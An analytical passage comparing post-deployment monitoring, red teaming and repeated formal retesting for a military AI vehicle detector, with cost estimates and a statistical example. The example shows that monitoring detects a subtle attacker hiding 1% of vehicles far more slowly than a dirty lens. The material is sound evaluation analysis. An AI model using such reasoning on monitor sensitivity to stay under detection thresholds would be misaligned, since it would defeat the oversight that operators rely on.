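An army that doesn't monitor its fielded system should probably pay for monitoring before it hires a red team. NIST calls monitoring after deployment a crucial practice. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) argues that red-teaming works well for specific technical vulnerabilities but can't effectively assess the harm a system does in real settings.

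Monitoring is much worse at revealing a careful attacker than a fault such as a dirty lens. Suppose the detector normally marks 400 vehicles a day. If traffic varied only by chance, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 20. A dirty lens that hides 10% of vehicles lowers the count by 40, and a monitor with a 5% risk of a false alarm would have an 80% chance of detecting this within two days. An attacker who hides 1% of vehicles lowers the count by four, and the same monitor would take about 155 days to reach the same chance of detection. Variation from weather and holidays would make detection even slower.

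The army also cannot buy monitoring as a finished product. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a literature review to describe the remaining gaps, barriers and open questions.

A full retest before every release could catch new flaws before the detector flew, so it would be better than either if it were quick and cheap. But suppose the formal test takes six weeks and costs $600,000. Repeating it 26 times a year would cost $15.6 million, almost ten times as much as the independent team, and the contractor would have three newer versions ready by the end of each test. The army could retrain only four times a year and pay $2.4 million, but analysts would use an outdated detector for longer, and repairs that needed retraining could wait months.

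Even a full retest would only sample the system's behavior, so the army should save it for changes that undermine the evidence from the last full test, such as a new type of camera.

Whether the independent team is worth its cost depends on how much harm a missed vehicle could do. Compared with yearly testing alone, the team shortens the time each flaw could be exploited by about 113 days. If six new flaws appear each year, that is roughly 680 days in total, at about $2,400 for each day removed. That seems cheap if the vehicles are missile launchers. If a city used the same detector to count cars for a traffic survey, monitoring and a yearly test would probably be enough.
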